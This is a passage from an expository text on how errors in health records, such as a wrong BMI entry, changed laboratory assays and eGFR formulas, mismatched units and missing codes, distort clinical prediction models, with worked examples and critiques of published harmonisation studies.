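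Early in 2021 the health service invited Reid for a Covid-19 vaccination sooner than his age justified. He did not understand why, and nobody could tell him. In the BBC's *AstraZeneca Covid vaccine death linked to GP surgery error*, his mother says that he rang the surgery and was told to count himself lucky. Liam Thorp, the Liverpool journalist whose height had been recorded as 6.2 cm, had made a similar call and learned of the mistake.

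Reid had his first dose of the Oxford AstraZeneca vaccine on 21 March 2021. On 7 April officials advised against giving it to people under 30 as a first dose, because of a rare risk of blood clots, but told those who had already had one dose to have the second. Reid had his second dose on 18 May. He died on 29 June from a clot in the veins that drain the brain, caused by an immune reaction to the vaccine.

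Experts told the inquest that a "combined vaccination monitoring and recall specification" had classed Reid as vulnerable because of the BMI from 2004. Longstaff accepted this, and wrote that Reid would not have had the vaccine before the advice changed, and "would not have died when he did", if nobody had recorded the wrong BMI or if the record system had flagged it. The experts also said that the health service could not feasibly have checked several items in each person's record while it was building the vaccination programme, and that it would be easier for GP software to check values as they are entered. Longstaff sent his report to the software suppliers, the doctors' organisations and NHS England.

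### Which system flagged him

NHS England (2024) cast doubt on this account in its reply. In February 2021 the health service had run QCovid on central records to find people at high risk, then added them to the Shielded Patient List and invited them for early vaccination. It used each person's latest BMI from the past five years, raised values below 15 to 15, lowered values above 47 to 47, and assumed 31 where it found none. Reid's entry was 17 years old, so the run would have given him a BMI of 31. NHS England concluded that the 2004 figure was unlikely to have put him on the list through QCovid. (Its letter gives the figure as 69.87, with two digits swapped.) It added that local health bodies could make their own lists, on which it could not comment.

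The doctors' union, the BMA (2024), agreed with the coroner and wrote that the wrong weight had informed NHS England's decision to invite Reid early. The BBC also reports that, according to his mother, the surgery said in 2023 that a raised BMI on its system could have triggered the invitation.

Both accounts may be right, because QCovid was only one route to an early invitation. PRIMIS, a unit at the University of Nottingham, had written a separate national specification with more than 17,000 codes and rules for assigning patients to priority groups. The health service used it to invite patients and monitor uptake, so it fits the coroner's phrase much better than QCovid does. NHS England did not discuss this specification in its reply. The vaccination programme gave priority to people with a BMI over 40, according to Oxford Sparks' *COVID-19 vaccine protects people of all body weights from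 hospitalisation and death* (2022), so a rule that simply checked the latest BMI would have identified Reid.

The replies to the coroner don't establish the main point, which is whether the PRIMIS rules limited how old a BMI could be. Evans, a clinical adviser to PRIMIS, later used Reid's record as an example in his talk. He proposed ignoring BMIs from childhood and those more than five years old, limiting the rest to 15–47 and using 31 where data are missing. The advice would make most sense if the vaccination rules had lacked at least some of these limits. If so, two parts of the same health service used different values for Reid's "BMI" within weeks of each other, 68.97 and 31, neither of which was a measurement of him as an adult.

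### Checking at entry or checking at use

Longstaff's main proposal was for software to flag unlikely values as staff type them in. TPP (2024), which supplied the practice's record system by the time of Reid's death, pointed out that the entry was already there when the practice moved its records from an older system in April 2019. TPP's software already rejects heights over 3 metres, weights over 500 kg and BMIs over 150. The BMI limit would stop a value of 28,000 like Thorp's but not Reid's 69, which TPP argued the software has to accept because an adult can have a BMI that high.

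TPP also listed later failures. The central data extraction had no check for unlikely BMIs, the practice did not catch the error when GPs were asked to review the patients flagged as high risk, and the vaccinator probably could not see the GP record. TPP wrote that if NHS England wanted BMI checks, it should set them nationally, and that they should not go off so often that staff stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

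The Royal College of General Practitioners (2024) thought a computer could easily have spotted the mistake. Reid's height was typical for his age, but a weight of about 65 kg would already have put him among the heaviest 0.4% of boys. The same number, 145, appeared in the height and weight fields, and his BMI had risen sharply since the last reading. The College expected a warning would have kept the entry out of the record. It also raised the problem of alert fatigue, since GPs already face a growing number of prompts in short consultations.

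EMIS (2024), whose older software the practice had used in 2004, saw no need for changes. Its current system shows previous values and a trend graph beside each new entry, and changes colour when a height is outside the expected range. NHS England wrote that there is currently no implementable way to validate a calculated value such as BMI across several fields. That seems inconsistent with the College's list, since comparing a weight with a height, or with last year's weight, takes very little computing. The harder problem is the number of false warnings such rules would produce, which none of the organisations estimated.

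Better checks at entry would also not correct values already in the record. Reid's stayed there for 17 years, through a change of software. The College therefore suggested, as a second safeguard, ignoring very old data when extracting records for a programme like this one. For a prediction model this safeguard is more dependable than entry checks, because the people running the model control what it reads but seldom control what a GP's software accepted years earlier.

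Neither safeguard helps with a wrong value that looks normal. Jukaku and Lamba (2025), in *Clerical error, clinical risk, and the automation of primary care*, describe a programme for patients with a BMI over 35 at a London surgery. Several patients who met the criterion turned out to have a normal weight and a faulty entry. The two doctors thought it likely that errors in the other direction had excluded some eligible patients, who then never came to an appointment where somebody could notice.

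A strict look-back limit has a cost too, because each old value that it discards leaves a gap for a default to fill.

### What QCovid assumed about missing data

NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* describes how the February 2021 run filled these gaps. NHS Digital, which then managed the health service's national data, chose defaults meant to err towards high risk, so that nobody vulnerable would be left out. A person with no recorded BMI got 31, which is in the obese range. A person with no recorded ethnicity or sex got the value with the highest risk. Only deprivation, which the model estimates from postcode, was set to the national average when the postcode was missing.

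Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported in March 2021 that about 430,000 patients had at least one default value. NHS Digital acknowledged that the results might overestimate the risk for some of them, but told Pulse that a single default was highly unlikely to put anyone on the shielding list. The run added 1.7 million people to the list, of whom 820,000 were to have priority for vaccination. GPs could see in the patient's record whether the run had used a default value.

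A default value can still determine whether someone with a real risk factor goes on the list. The threshold was an absolute risk of 0.5% or a relative risk of 10, meaning ten times the risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. Clift and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old Black African man with type 2 diabetes and a BMI of 27.7, whose relative risk is 10.84. Pulse reported that the run treated people of unknown ethnicity as Black. If that meant Black African, a white man with the same age, diabetes and BMI but no recorded ethnicity would also have scored 10.84 and gone on the list. His score would have been lower if his ethnicity had been recorded.

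NHS Digital described 31 as the midpoint BMI in the population data, possibly because it is halfway between the limits of 15 and 47. It is higher than a typical person's BMI. About 76% of the recorded BMIs in the data behind QCovid were below 30, and the median was probably around 26.

The developers had handled missing values differently. BMI was missing for 15% of their patients and ethnicity for 19%. They used multiple imputation, which estimates each missing value from the patient's other data, with some random variation to reflect the uncertainty. They did this five times, fitted the model to each completed dataset and combined the results. The method assumes that people with a missing value are no different from others with similar recorded data. When the team tested the model on other practices, they imputed again, this time without using data on who had died, to imitate real use.

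The model did very well in that test, with a c-statistic of about 0.93 for deaths in both men and women. But the test used imputed inputs, while the national run used fixed ones. The look-back periods also differed, since the paper's methods describe the latest recorded value without mentioning a five-year limit. These differences count as mismatches under the definition used for clinical models, although NHS Digital introduced them on purpose and published them.

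The high default probably made the risk estimates less accurate. People without a recorded BMI made up 15% of the development data but only 8% of the Covid-19 deaths, most likely because younger and healthier people visit their doctor less often. The default is easier to defend as a precaution, because the list was meant to include people who might be vulnerable, and GPs could remove them. However, some patients shielded without needing to, and practices had to answer their questions. NHS Digital also warned that GPs who entered a patient into the online version of QCovid might get a different risk, partly because the defaults might differ.

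### A new troponin test under the old name

Hospitals can also change what a variable measures by replacing the laboratory test, as they have done more than once with troponin, a marker of heart damage.

In October 2021, three Scottish hospitals switched from a test for troponin I to one for troponin T, a related protein. Both were high-sensitivity tests reported in nanograms per litre, and a result below 5 counted as low risk on either. *Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification* (Li, Boeddinghaus and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,146 patients with a suspected heart attack or related condition who came before the switch with 12,703 who came after it. The share classed as low risk fell from 57.3% to 17.6%, and the share discharged after a single test fell from 47% to 30%.

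Both tests use a cut-off of 5, but researchers arrived at it in different ways. It is the lowest concentration that the troponin T test can detect, while the cut-off for troponin I came from studies of which patients could safely go home. Patients below 5 on the new test had a median age of 41, compared with 52 on the old test. Within a year, 0.2% of them had a heart attack, an admission for heart failure or a cardiovascular death, compared with 0.8% before. A model that added risk for a troponin of 5 or more would have added it for 43% of patients in September 2021 and 82% a few months later. The comparison involves different patients in different years, but differences between patients are unlikely to explain a change this large in the same three hospitals.

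The earlier move from conventional to high-sensitivity tests had a similar effect on the simpler input "troponin elevated". *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* reports that in ten Scottish hospitals, the new test reclassified 1,771 (17.1%) of the 10,360 patients whose results were above its diagnostic limit. Doctors use the GRACE score to estimate the risk of death in such patients. In its original version for deaths in hospital, an elevated cardiac marker is one of eight items and adds 14 points. A reclassified patient with 100 points from the other items would move from low risk (108 or less) to intermediate risk (114).

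Such a change may not affect everyone equally. *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay* reports that after Swedish coronary units adopted a high-sensitivity test, the proportion of patients above the diagnostic threshold rose by 24.3% among women and 14.8% among men. The units introduced separate thresholds for women and men at the same time, so the figures combine the effects of both changes. Both would also affect the input to a model that receives troponin only as "elevated" or not.

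### A new formula for kidney function

The same creatinine result can give different eGFR values, depending on the formula. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and the 2009 version of the widely used CKD-EPI formula also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. The 2021 version omits race. A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that all US laboratories adopt it immediately, according to ADLM's *Improving Equity in Chronic Kidney Disease Care*.

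*Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* applied several eGFR formulas to the same 9,361 Americans in a blood pressure trial. The 2009 and 2021 formulas gave similar means, 72.5 and 73.2, but a European formula, EKFC, gave 64.6, and the share of participants classified as having chronic kidney disease rose from 37% to 46.4%. Switching to EKFC would therefore change a yes-or-no input for kidney disease for many people, even with the same blood samples.

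The average for the 2021 formula is small because it combines changes in opposite directions. The kidney failure risk equation was developed with the 2009 formula. The table shows the five-year risk it predicts for two 70-year-old American men, each with a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL and an albumin-creatinine ratio of 1,000 mg/g.

| | eGFR, 2009 formula | eGFR, 2021 formula | Risk with 2009 eGFR | Risk with 2021 eGFR |
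|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 38 | 35 | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Man of another race | 33 | 35 | 24.3% | 20.0% |

The Black man's predicted risk rises by about a third and the other man's falls by nearly a fifth. A hospital that monitored only the average eGFR or the average risk could easily miss both changes.

*The Kidney Failure Risk Equation* (2023) tested the equation with the 2021 eGFR formula in 59 groups of patients, 312,424 people in all, and it still generally performed well in those with an eGFR below 45. A change of formula can have little effect on the overall results while mattering a good deal to individual patients.

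The blood marker used to estimate eGFR can also change. Some laboratories now use cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys filter, when creatinine may be unreliable. Créon and colleagues calculated eGFR in several ways for 27,125 people in Stockholm who had both markers measured on the same day. The results for four of these methods are below. Negative calibration intercepts again mean that the predicted risks were too high.

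| Formula and blood marker | Median eGFR | Intercept, two-year risk | Intercept, five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI (2009), creatinine | 45 | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| EKFC, creatinine | 42 | −0.02 | −0.57 |
| CKD-EPI (2012), cystatin C | 37 | −0.40 | −1.02 |
| EKFC, cystatin C | 40 | 0.00 | −0.62 |

The choice of formula made a clear difference only with cystatin C, where the CKD-EPI version overestimated risk more than any other. The predicted five-year risks were too high in all four rows. Créon and colleagues link this to the many elderly patients who died before their kidneys failed.

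Two formulas can give eGFR values that differ by as much as 25 units for the same person. In the kidney equation, a fall of 5 units multiplies exp(S) by 1.74, and a fall of 25 multiplies it by 16. But the AUROC in Stockholm was between 0.95 and 0.97 for every formula and marker, so it would not show that a laboratory had switched from creatinine to cystatin C.

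## Units of measurement

Two laboratories can report different numbers for the same blood sample simply because they use different units. Multiplying by a known factor corrects the mismatch, but only if the record gives the right unit. In large collections of health records, the unit is often misspelt, wrong or missing.

### Why one test has several units

Laboratories can report the amount of a substance by weight or by number of molecules. American laboratories usually report glucose by weight, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while British ones report it by number, in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The conversion depends on molecular weight, so each substance has its own factor. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* (Shi, Prins and colleagues, 2021), which uses records from Belgian general practices, converts mmol/L to mg/dL by multiplying by 18 for glucose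 and by 11.312 for creatinine. A function that uses the same factor for every test will therefore be wrong for most tests.

Other differences come from prefixes. C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation, can arrive in milligrams per litre or per decilitre. For *Laboratory-Reported Normal Value Ranges Should Not Be Used to Diagnose Periprosthetic Joint Infection*, Forte, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2022) contacted 85 American laboratories, most of them in the northeast. Of the 80 that gave a unit for CRP, 59% used mg/L and 41% used mg/dL. The international definition of an infected artificial joint has a CRP cut-off of 10 mg/L. A result of 3 mg/dL is 30 mg/L, three times that cut-off, but software that ignores the unit will treat it as normal.

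Haematocrit, the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up, may be recorded as 41 (per cent) or 0.41. Laboratories report each type of white blood cell as a count or as a percentage of all white cells, and no fixed factor converts one to the other. Converting a percentage to a count requires the same patient's total white cell count. For example, if 30% of white cells are lymphocytes and the total is 6 billion cells per litre, the lymphocyte count is 1.8 billion per litre.

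The table lists common conversions. Apart from the one for D-dimer, which is approximate, they follow from molecular weights, prefixes or an agreed formula.

| Quantity | Conversion | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | mmol/L × 18.0 = mg/dL | 5.0 → 90 | Molecular weight 180.2 |
| Glucose | g/L × 100 = mg/dL | 0.9 → 90 | Prefixes |
| Creatinine | mg/dL × 88.4 = µmol/L | 1.0 → 88.4 | Molecular weight 113.1 |
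| Total cholesterol | mmol/L × 38.7 = mg/dL | 5.2 → 201 | Molecular weight 386.7 |
| Triglycerides | mmol/L × 88.6 = mg/dL | 1.3 → 115 | Average molecular weight about 886 |
| Haemoglobin | mmol/L × 1.61 = g/dL | 8.5 → 13.7 | Weight of one protein chain, about 16,100 |
| C-reactive protein | mg/dL × 10 = mg/L | 3 → 30 | Prefixes |
| Albumin-creatinine ratio | mg/mmol × 8.84 = mg/g | 30 → 265 | Molecular weight of creatinine |
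| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | (% − 2.15) × 10.93 = mmol/mol | 6.5 → 48 | Agreed formula between two reference methods |
| D-dimer | D-dimer units × 2 ≈ fibrinogen-equivalent units | 0.5 → 1.0 | Weights of the two proteins |
| Noradrenaline | dose as base × 2 = dose as tartrate | 0.5 → 1.0 | Molecular weights 169 and 337 |

Converting HbA1c from % to mmol/mol requires a subtraction as well as a multiplication, as does converting temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Software that stores only one multiplier per pair of units can't do either conversion correctly.

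### Two quantities under one label

D-dimer is a fragment that blood clots release as they break down, and doctors use it to rule out clots in the legs and lungs. Some manufacturers report the weight of the fragment, in D-dimer units (DDU). Others report the weight of the fibrinogen it came from, in fibrinogen-equivalent units (FEU), which gives a figure about twice as high. Both results can be labelled mg/L. The Croatian guideline *National recommendations for blood collection, processing, performance and reporting of results* notes that the leaflets in some approved test kits don't state which unit the kit uses, so the laboratory may not know.

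Forte and colleagues asked 82 laboratories about D-dimer and found six combinations of unit prefix and unit type (FEU or DDU). The same blood sample could be reported as 1,000, 500, 1 or 0.5, depending on the laboratory. Software can easily detect a thousandfold difference but not a twofold one. Thirteen laboratories used ng/mL FEU and another 13 used ng/mL DDU, so in this survey a result marked only "ng/mL" was equally likely to be either. The joint infection definition sets its D-dimer cut-off at 860 ng/mL FEU, and a patient at 1,400 ng/mL FEU would fall below it if the result arrived as 700 ng/mL DDU and was used without conversion.

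Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2022), in the letter *How to use and report data on D‐dimer testing*, criticised a score for predicting clots and bleeding in Covid-19 patients that grouped D-dimer as under 0.5, 0.5 to 2.0, or over 2.0 µg/mL. A patient with 0.8 µg/mL in fibrinogen equivalent units (FEU) belongs in the middle group, but the same measurement is about 0.4 µg/mL in D-dimer units (DDU), which falls in the lowest.

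*Standardization of D‐dimer reporting in the COVID‐19 era* reports that a committee of the International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis has recommended that everyone report D-dimer in fibrinogen equivalent units (FEU), and it supports the proposal. The same article gives the age-adjusted cut-off for older patients as age times 10 mg/L, but the usual rule is age times 10 µg/L. Taken literally, the printed formula sets the cut-off a thousand times too high.

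Standard unit codes don't fully solve this. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) lets a laboratory write "mg/L{FEU}", but text in curly brackets is only a comment. Software that compares two UCUM units ignores it, so the distinction has to come from the code for the test.

Drug doses have a similar problem. The dose of noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which raises blood pressure in patients with septic shock, is a sign of how ill they are. Manufacturers sell the drug as a salt, and staff may record the weight of either the salt or the active molecule, called the base. Both weights are recorded in micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). The letter *Norepinephrine formulation for equivalent vasopressive score* cites an international survey in which half of 820 respondents did not know which formulation their own hospital unit used.

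In *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction in septic shock patients*, Morales, Wendel-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied 4,086 patients from MIMIC-IV, a version of the Boston research database that records norepinephrine doses as base. They converted each patient's highest first-day dose into the equivalent weight of each salt and predicted death within 28 days from the dose alone.

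| Recorded dose (µg/kg/min) | Predicted mortality if the dose is base | If it is tartrate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 54% |

A norepinephrine dose recorded as 1.0 µg/kg/min of tartrate contains only 0.5 of base. A model fitted to the Boston data, which record base, would predict 83% mortality for this patient instead of 54% if it were installed in a hospital that records tartrate. The mismatch changes this model's predictions less at small doses, but it can still move a recorded dose across a cut-off. The SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, gives its maximum points for circulation when the dose exceeds 0.1 µg/kg/min. A patient on 0.08 of base is under that limit, but the same infusion recorded as 0.16 of tartrate exceeds it.

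### How often units vary or go missing

Records pooled from many sources can use several units for the same measurement. At the drug company AstraZeneca, Kumar, Arnold and colleagues (2022) combined the records of 1.86 million people with chronic kidney disease from five databases in Britain, the United States and Japan. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* reports up to six units for creatinine but lists eight, perhaps because no single database used all eight. Six of them are units of concentration: mol/L, mmol/L, µmol/L, g/L, mg/L and mg/dL. The other two can't be right as written, since "microU/L" is a unit of enzyme activity and "mmol" is an amount without a volume.

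Units are often missing in the general practice records linked to UK Biobank, a research study of about 500,000 British adults. *A semi-supervised approach for rapidly creating clinical biomarker phenotypes in the UK Biobank* (Denaxas, Shah and colleagues, 2020) covers 31 common measurements extracted from these records for about 221,000 participants. Units were missing for 78% of blood pressure readings and 49% of readings of FEV1, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second. But for several types of white blood cell, 95% of measurements had a unit.

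Much of the gap comes from how each supplier's software stores results. The English data from TPP had a field for the value but not for the unit. Vision stored units as numeric codes that researchers had to look up in a separate file, and the Scottish records held them as free text, in 101 spellings that the team reduced to 53. The 95% figure almost certainly excludes TPP, which supplied 72% of the lymphocyte counts, so the true share of white cell results without a unit is probably much higher than 5%.

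A missing unit does little harm when nearly everybody uses the same one. Doctors almost always measure blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, so a reading of 136 is clear enough without a unit. A missing unit is riskier for FEV1, because doctors also express it as a percentage of the value expected for the patient's age, sex and height. Clinicians on the UK Biobank team had to remove the codes for percentages from the list the software had proposed.

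The largest of these efforts is the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which pools American health records for research on Covid-19. *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements* (Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2022) describes work on N3C's table of 3.1 billion measurement records from 55 data partners, and 41% of the records lacked units. The team assembled 52 variables relevant to Covid-19 from the table's more than 19,000 measurement concepts. They harmonised 88.1% of the values that had units and inferred a unit for 78.2% of the records that had none, leaving the rest of those records unusable.

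### Harmonising units step by step

Unit harmonisation means converting all values of a variable to one chosen unit. In a research database, the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. *Harmonizing measurement numeric values and units*, a thread on the forum of the group that maintains the widely used OMOP common data model, recommends converting mixed units while loading the data, with the same target unit at every site. In a finished prediction model, however, the coefficients already determine the unit of each variable. If a model's weight coefficient is per pound and the hospital's database stores kilograms, the weights still have to be converted to pounds before the model can use them.

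The next step is to standardize the unit labels and convert the values. Shi and colleagues matched each label to the closest entry in a list of valid units for that test. To score a match, they counted the characters that had to be changed, added or deleted, divided by the length of the longer label, and subtracted the result from 1, so identical labels score 1. They accepted scores of at least 0.5. This corrects many typing mistakes, but "mg/L" and "mg/dL" differ by one character and score 0.8. If the true unit is missing from the list, the software may substitute one that differs by a factor of 10 or 1,000. In the N3C project, clinicians reviewed every conversion formula before the team applied it.

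A range check follows, usually against limits that clinicians consider possible. Bradwell and colleagues deleted any converted value outside the accepted range. Kumar and colleagues excluded results with implausible values or unverifiable units, which removed less than 1% of their laboratory data.

Where the unit is missing, researchers can infer it from the values. Kumar and colleagues labelled all the haemoglobin results without a unit in a database as g/dL if, taken together, they ranged from 3 to 22 with a suitable distribution. Bradwell and colleagues used a more formal method. When a partner had sent no units at all for a measurement, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare its results with those pooled from all partners. The test finds the largest difference between the two sets in the share of results below any one value. If 80% of one set and 30% of the other are below 1.5,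 the difference at that value is 0.5.

The method works well when the units give very different numbers. A batch of creatinine results around 80 barely overlaps with a pool in mg/dL, where most results are near 1, so the gap is close to its maximum of 1. A unit mismatch is much harder to detect for D-dimer, because results in DDU are only about half those in FEU. If the logarithms of the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a batch in DDU and a pool in FEU have a gap of only 0.27. A hospital whose patients had D-dimer levels half as high as elsewhere would produce the same gap with no difference in units.

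The last step is to keep a record of every change. Kumar and colleagues stored the original value and unit next to the converted ones. In *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) added a ledger to each record they altered. It lists the changed fields, their old values and the reason, so that an analyst can undo any step.

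### Six billion laboratory results

Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson's study is the largest test of unit harmonisation so far. They work for ConcertAI, an American data company, and used its records of about 10 million cancer patients from 2015 to 2025. The records contained 6.34 billion numeric results under 428 test codes from LOINC, the standard code system for laboratory tests.

The software looks up each result's test code, unit and value in three tables. The first gives the preferred unit and a reasonable range of values for each test. The second lists contradictory pairs of test code and unit, with a better code for each. The third lists conversion factors, including entries for common typing mistakes and missing units. The software makes a change only if the resulting value lies in the reasonable range for the new combination.

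For example, a blood glucose result of 5.4 mmol/L may have a test code that applies only to glucose reported by weight. The software keeps the unit and replaces the code with the one for glucose in moles. The unit and code then agree, but a prediction model that uses only results with the weight code will now miss this one.

A glucose of 95 g/dL is impossible, since it would mean nearly a kilogram of sugar per litre of blood. The software can either multiply by 1,000 to convert to mg/dL, or treat the unit as a typo for mg/dL and keep the 95. It uses 95 mg/dL because only that result falls within the reasonable range of 40 to 400 mg/dL. If the range doesn't single out one result, the software uses the one closer to the median for that test.

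Before the process, 73.1% of results had the preferred unit for their test, and afterwards 99.7% did. The share with any unit rose from 92.7% to 99.8%, so about 450 million results gained a unit. The number of test codes with at least 99% of results in the preferred unit rose from 125 to 370 out of 428.

These figures measure agreement with the company's own reference table, not how many results are now correct. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson set the ranges from quantiles of their own data, and the software accepts a change only if the new value falls within them, so a wrong guess that produces a plausible value counts as a success. They compared the distribution of changed results with that of results known to be correct and investigated differences. This would expose a faulty rule that affected many records, but not scattered mistakes. Checking a sample against the original laboratory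 reports would have given an error rate, but they did not do this.

The starting figure of 73.1% also makes the data look worse than they were. A platelet count in 10⁹/L has the same value as one in thousands per microlitre, but it failed the test because the second form is the table's preferred unit. The results do not separate such harmless differences from dangerous ones for the database as a whole.

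Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson describe three subsets of the data, from different record systems, as independent tests of the method. In each subset, at least 99.6% of results ended up in the preferred unit. However, the reference table's means and medians came from all four datasets, including these three. The three subsets together contain 8.5 billion results, more than the 6.34 billion in the full database, and the paper does not explain why.

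The paper's printed tables contain the kind of mistakes its method is meant to correct. They give three different codes for blood glucose by weight: 26515-7, 2339-0 and 1920-8. Only 2339-0 is correct. The code 26515-7 is for a platelet count, which the same table also lists correctly, and 1920-8 is for a liver enzyme. The factor for converting g/L to mg/dL is given as 1 but should be 100. The median and mean columns also look swapped, because the "median" is higher for all three tests shown, whereas such results usually have a long tail of high values that pulls the mean above the median.

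These errors may be only in print, since the paper's tables are simplified versions of the files that the software reads. If the factor of 1 were also in the files, a glucose of 0.9 g/L would become 0.9 mg/dL instead of 90. The range check would reject it, and the result would stay unconverted. The check catches fewer errors when a test has a wide range. For kappa light chains, proteins that some blood cancers produce, the reasonable range is 0.1 to 5,000 mg/L, so a hundredfold error could turn a result of 20 mg/L into 0.2 and still pass.

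### When the value can reveal the unit

If the conversion factor between two candidate units is larger than the ratio of the highest plausible value to the lowest, no value can be plausible in both units, so a single plausible value is enough to identify the unit. If the factor is smaller, some values are plausible in both.

| Test | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest | Candidate units | Factor | Can one number fit both? |
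|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 3–22 g/dL (Kumar and colleagues) | 7.3 | g/dL, g/L | 10 | No |
| Haemoglobin | Same | 7.3 | g/dL, mmol/L | 1.61 | Yes |
| Creatinine | 0.1–5 mg/dL (Shi and colleagues) | 50 | mg/dL, µmol/L | 88.4 | No |
| Glucose | 40–400 mg/dL (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson) | 10 | mg/dL, mmol/L | 18 | No |
| Glucose | 20–800 mg/dL (including emergencies) | 40 | mg/dL, mmol/L | 18 | Yes |
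| Kappa light chains | 0.1–5,000 mg/L (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson) | 50,000 | mg/L, mg/dL | 10 | Yes |

As the two glucose rows show, a range of 40 to 400 mg/dL leaves no ambiguity only because it excludes the sickest patients. A value of 25 without a unit could be 25 mg/dL, which is life-threateningly low, or 25 mmol/L, which is 450 mg/dL and dangerously high. Narrow limits can also rule out the correct unit and leave only the wrong one. Many dialysis patients have a creatinine of about 10 mg/dL. With limits of 0.1 to 5 mg/dL, a 10 without a unit is too high to be in mg/dL but passes as µmol/L, so it is converted to 0.11 mg/dL, far below normal.

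Shi and colleagues' method can also lose a patient's real result even when the unit is known. To correct misplaced zeros, it shifts the decimal point of an abnormal value to bring it as close as possible to the normal range, so a blood pressure of 9 becomes 90. Its normal range for creatinine is 0.6 to 1.3 mg/dL. By the rule as written, a true 8 mg/dL, a sign of kidney failure, would become a normal 0.8. The software may not always do this, because the paper also describes a cholesterol of 1,030 mg/dL that the method would delete, though it could be genuine.

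The team judged the method partly by the share of values in the normal range afterwards. For white blood cell counts, that share rose from 34% to 98%, and nearly 10% of the counts were deleted. Laboratories usually set a normal range to include 95% of healthy people, so 98% is suspiciously high for a database that includes sick people, unless the team used a wider range than usual.

Singer, Vintilescu and colleagues (2026) made such guesses in *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne*, a Romanian study of hospital records from 80 women. Some fasting glucose values seemed to be in mmol/L with the decimal point missing, so the team read 45 as 4.5 mmol/L and multiplied 45 by 1.8 to get 81 mg/dL, a normal result. But 45 mg/dL is also a possible glucose level, and a dangerous one. The study defines low blood sugar as anything below 70 mg/dL.

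The guess was reasonable for these patients, since few women who see a dermatologist have a fasting glucose of 45 mg/dL. Singer and colleagues also flagged the converted records and repeated their main analyses without them. The same rule could be badly wrong elsewhere. If 1% of a clinic's glucose results have lost their decimal point and 0.1% are truly that low, the rule is right for 10 of every 11 such values. On a ward for patients on insulin, where 2% are truly that low and only 0.1% have lost the point, it is right for 1 of every 21. The other 20 are dangerously low results that a prediction model would receive as normal.

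Newer methods use more of the record. Truveta, an American health data company, reported in 2026 on a model that infers a missing unit from the patient's wider history as well as the value. It was right 99–100% of the time for most units of weight, height and temperature, but only 83% of the time for heights in metres. The wider history should help with ordinary results, but it may help least with results that don't fit it, such as those caused by sudden kidney failure. Those results matter most for a model meant to detect deterioration.

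### Using the same rules on live data

Harmonisation can itself create a training-serving mismatch. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson write that their method is for research on existing records and "not intended for integration into direct point-of-care clinical decision-making". If developers fit a model to data cleaned with it and the hospital then feeds the model uncleaned results, the live inputs will contain unit errors that the development data did not. Similarly, if range checks remove every glucose above 400 mg/dL from the development data, the model will still receive values such as 600 in use. Someone has to decide in advance whether the model should use such a value, cap it or return no risk estimate.

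Comparing distributions requires a batch of results, so it can't check the unit of a single patient's blood test. The hospital can instead confirm the unit once with each laboratory for each test and store it in a table that both the development code and the live system read. Each entry is valid only until the laboratory changes its unit. If the feed includes units, software can compare each one with the table and stop when they differ. If the feed sends only numbers, as TPP's did for UK Biobank, a change of unit will appear only as a shift in the values. A twofold shift, like that between FEU and DDU, may look like a change in the patients.

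## Codes and terminologies

Health records store most facts, such as a creatinine result, as dated entries, each with a code. The software that supplies a model's data searches for particular codes, so the model never receives an entry whose code is not on the search list.

Many of these codes are local, meaning that a hospital or laboratory made them up for its own tests, drugs and observations. In the Boston intensive care units whose records make up the MIMIC database, heart rate was item 211 until 2008 and item 220045 after the hospital changed its software, according to *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019). Standard terminologies are meant to give each thing the same identifier everywhere. LOINC covers tests and observations, ICD covers diagnoses, and SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts of nearly every kind. British general practices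 long used two versions of Read codes, Read version 2 and Clinical Terms Version 3 (CTV3).

Two kinds of list connect these codes to a model. A code mapping links each local code to a standard one, or each code in an old terminology to its equivalent in a new one. A value set lists all the codes that count as one input. The Boston software, for example, had separate items for glucose from a finger prick, in serum and in whole blood, so anyone building a "glucose" input from those records has to decide whether to include all three.

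### A missing code looks like good health

A diabetes input is usually 1 if the record contains a code from the value set and 0 if it doesn't, so a patient whose doctor recorded diabetes under a code missing from the value set gets a 0. A range check won't catch this error because 0 is a valid input, and the correct one for most people. A missing creatinine result is easier to detect because it leaves a gap that can be counted.

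Suppose a model doubles the odds of a heart attack for patients with diabetes, and a patient's other inputs give a risk of 7%. With diabetes, the risk is 13%. NICE recommends offering statins above 10%, so a missing diabetes code would put this patient below the threshold.

A value set can also contain codes that don't belong there, and then the variable is 1 for people without the condition. Darke, Cassidy and colleagues measured both kinds of error in UK Biobank's general practice records by comparing the coded diagnoses with what participants reported at their first study visit (*Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data*, 2021).

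| Condition | Share of people reporting it who had a code | Share of people with a code who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 94% | 96% |
| Hypertension | 72% | 93% |
| Stroke | 56% | 65% |
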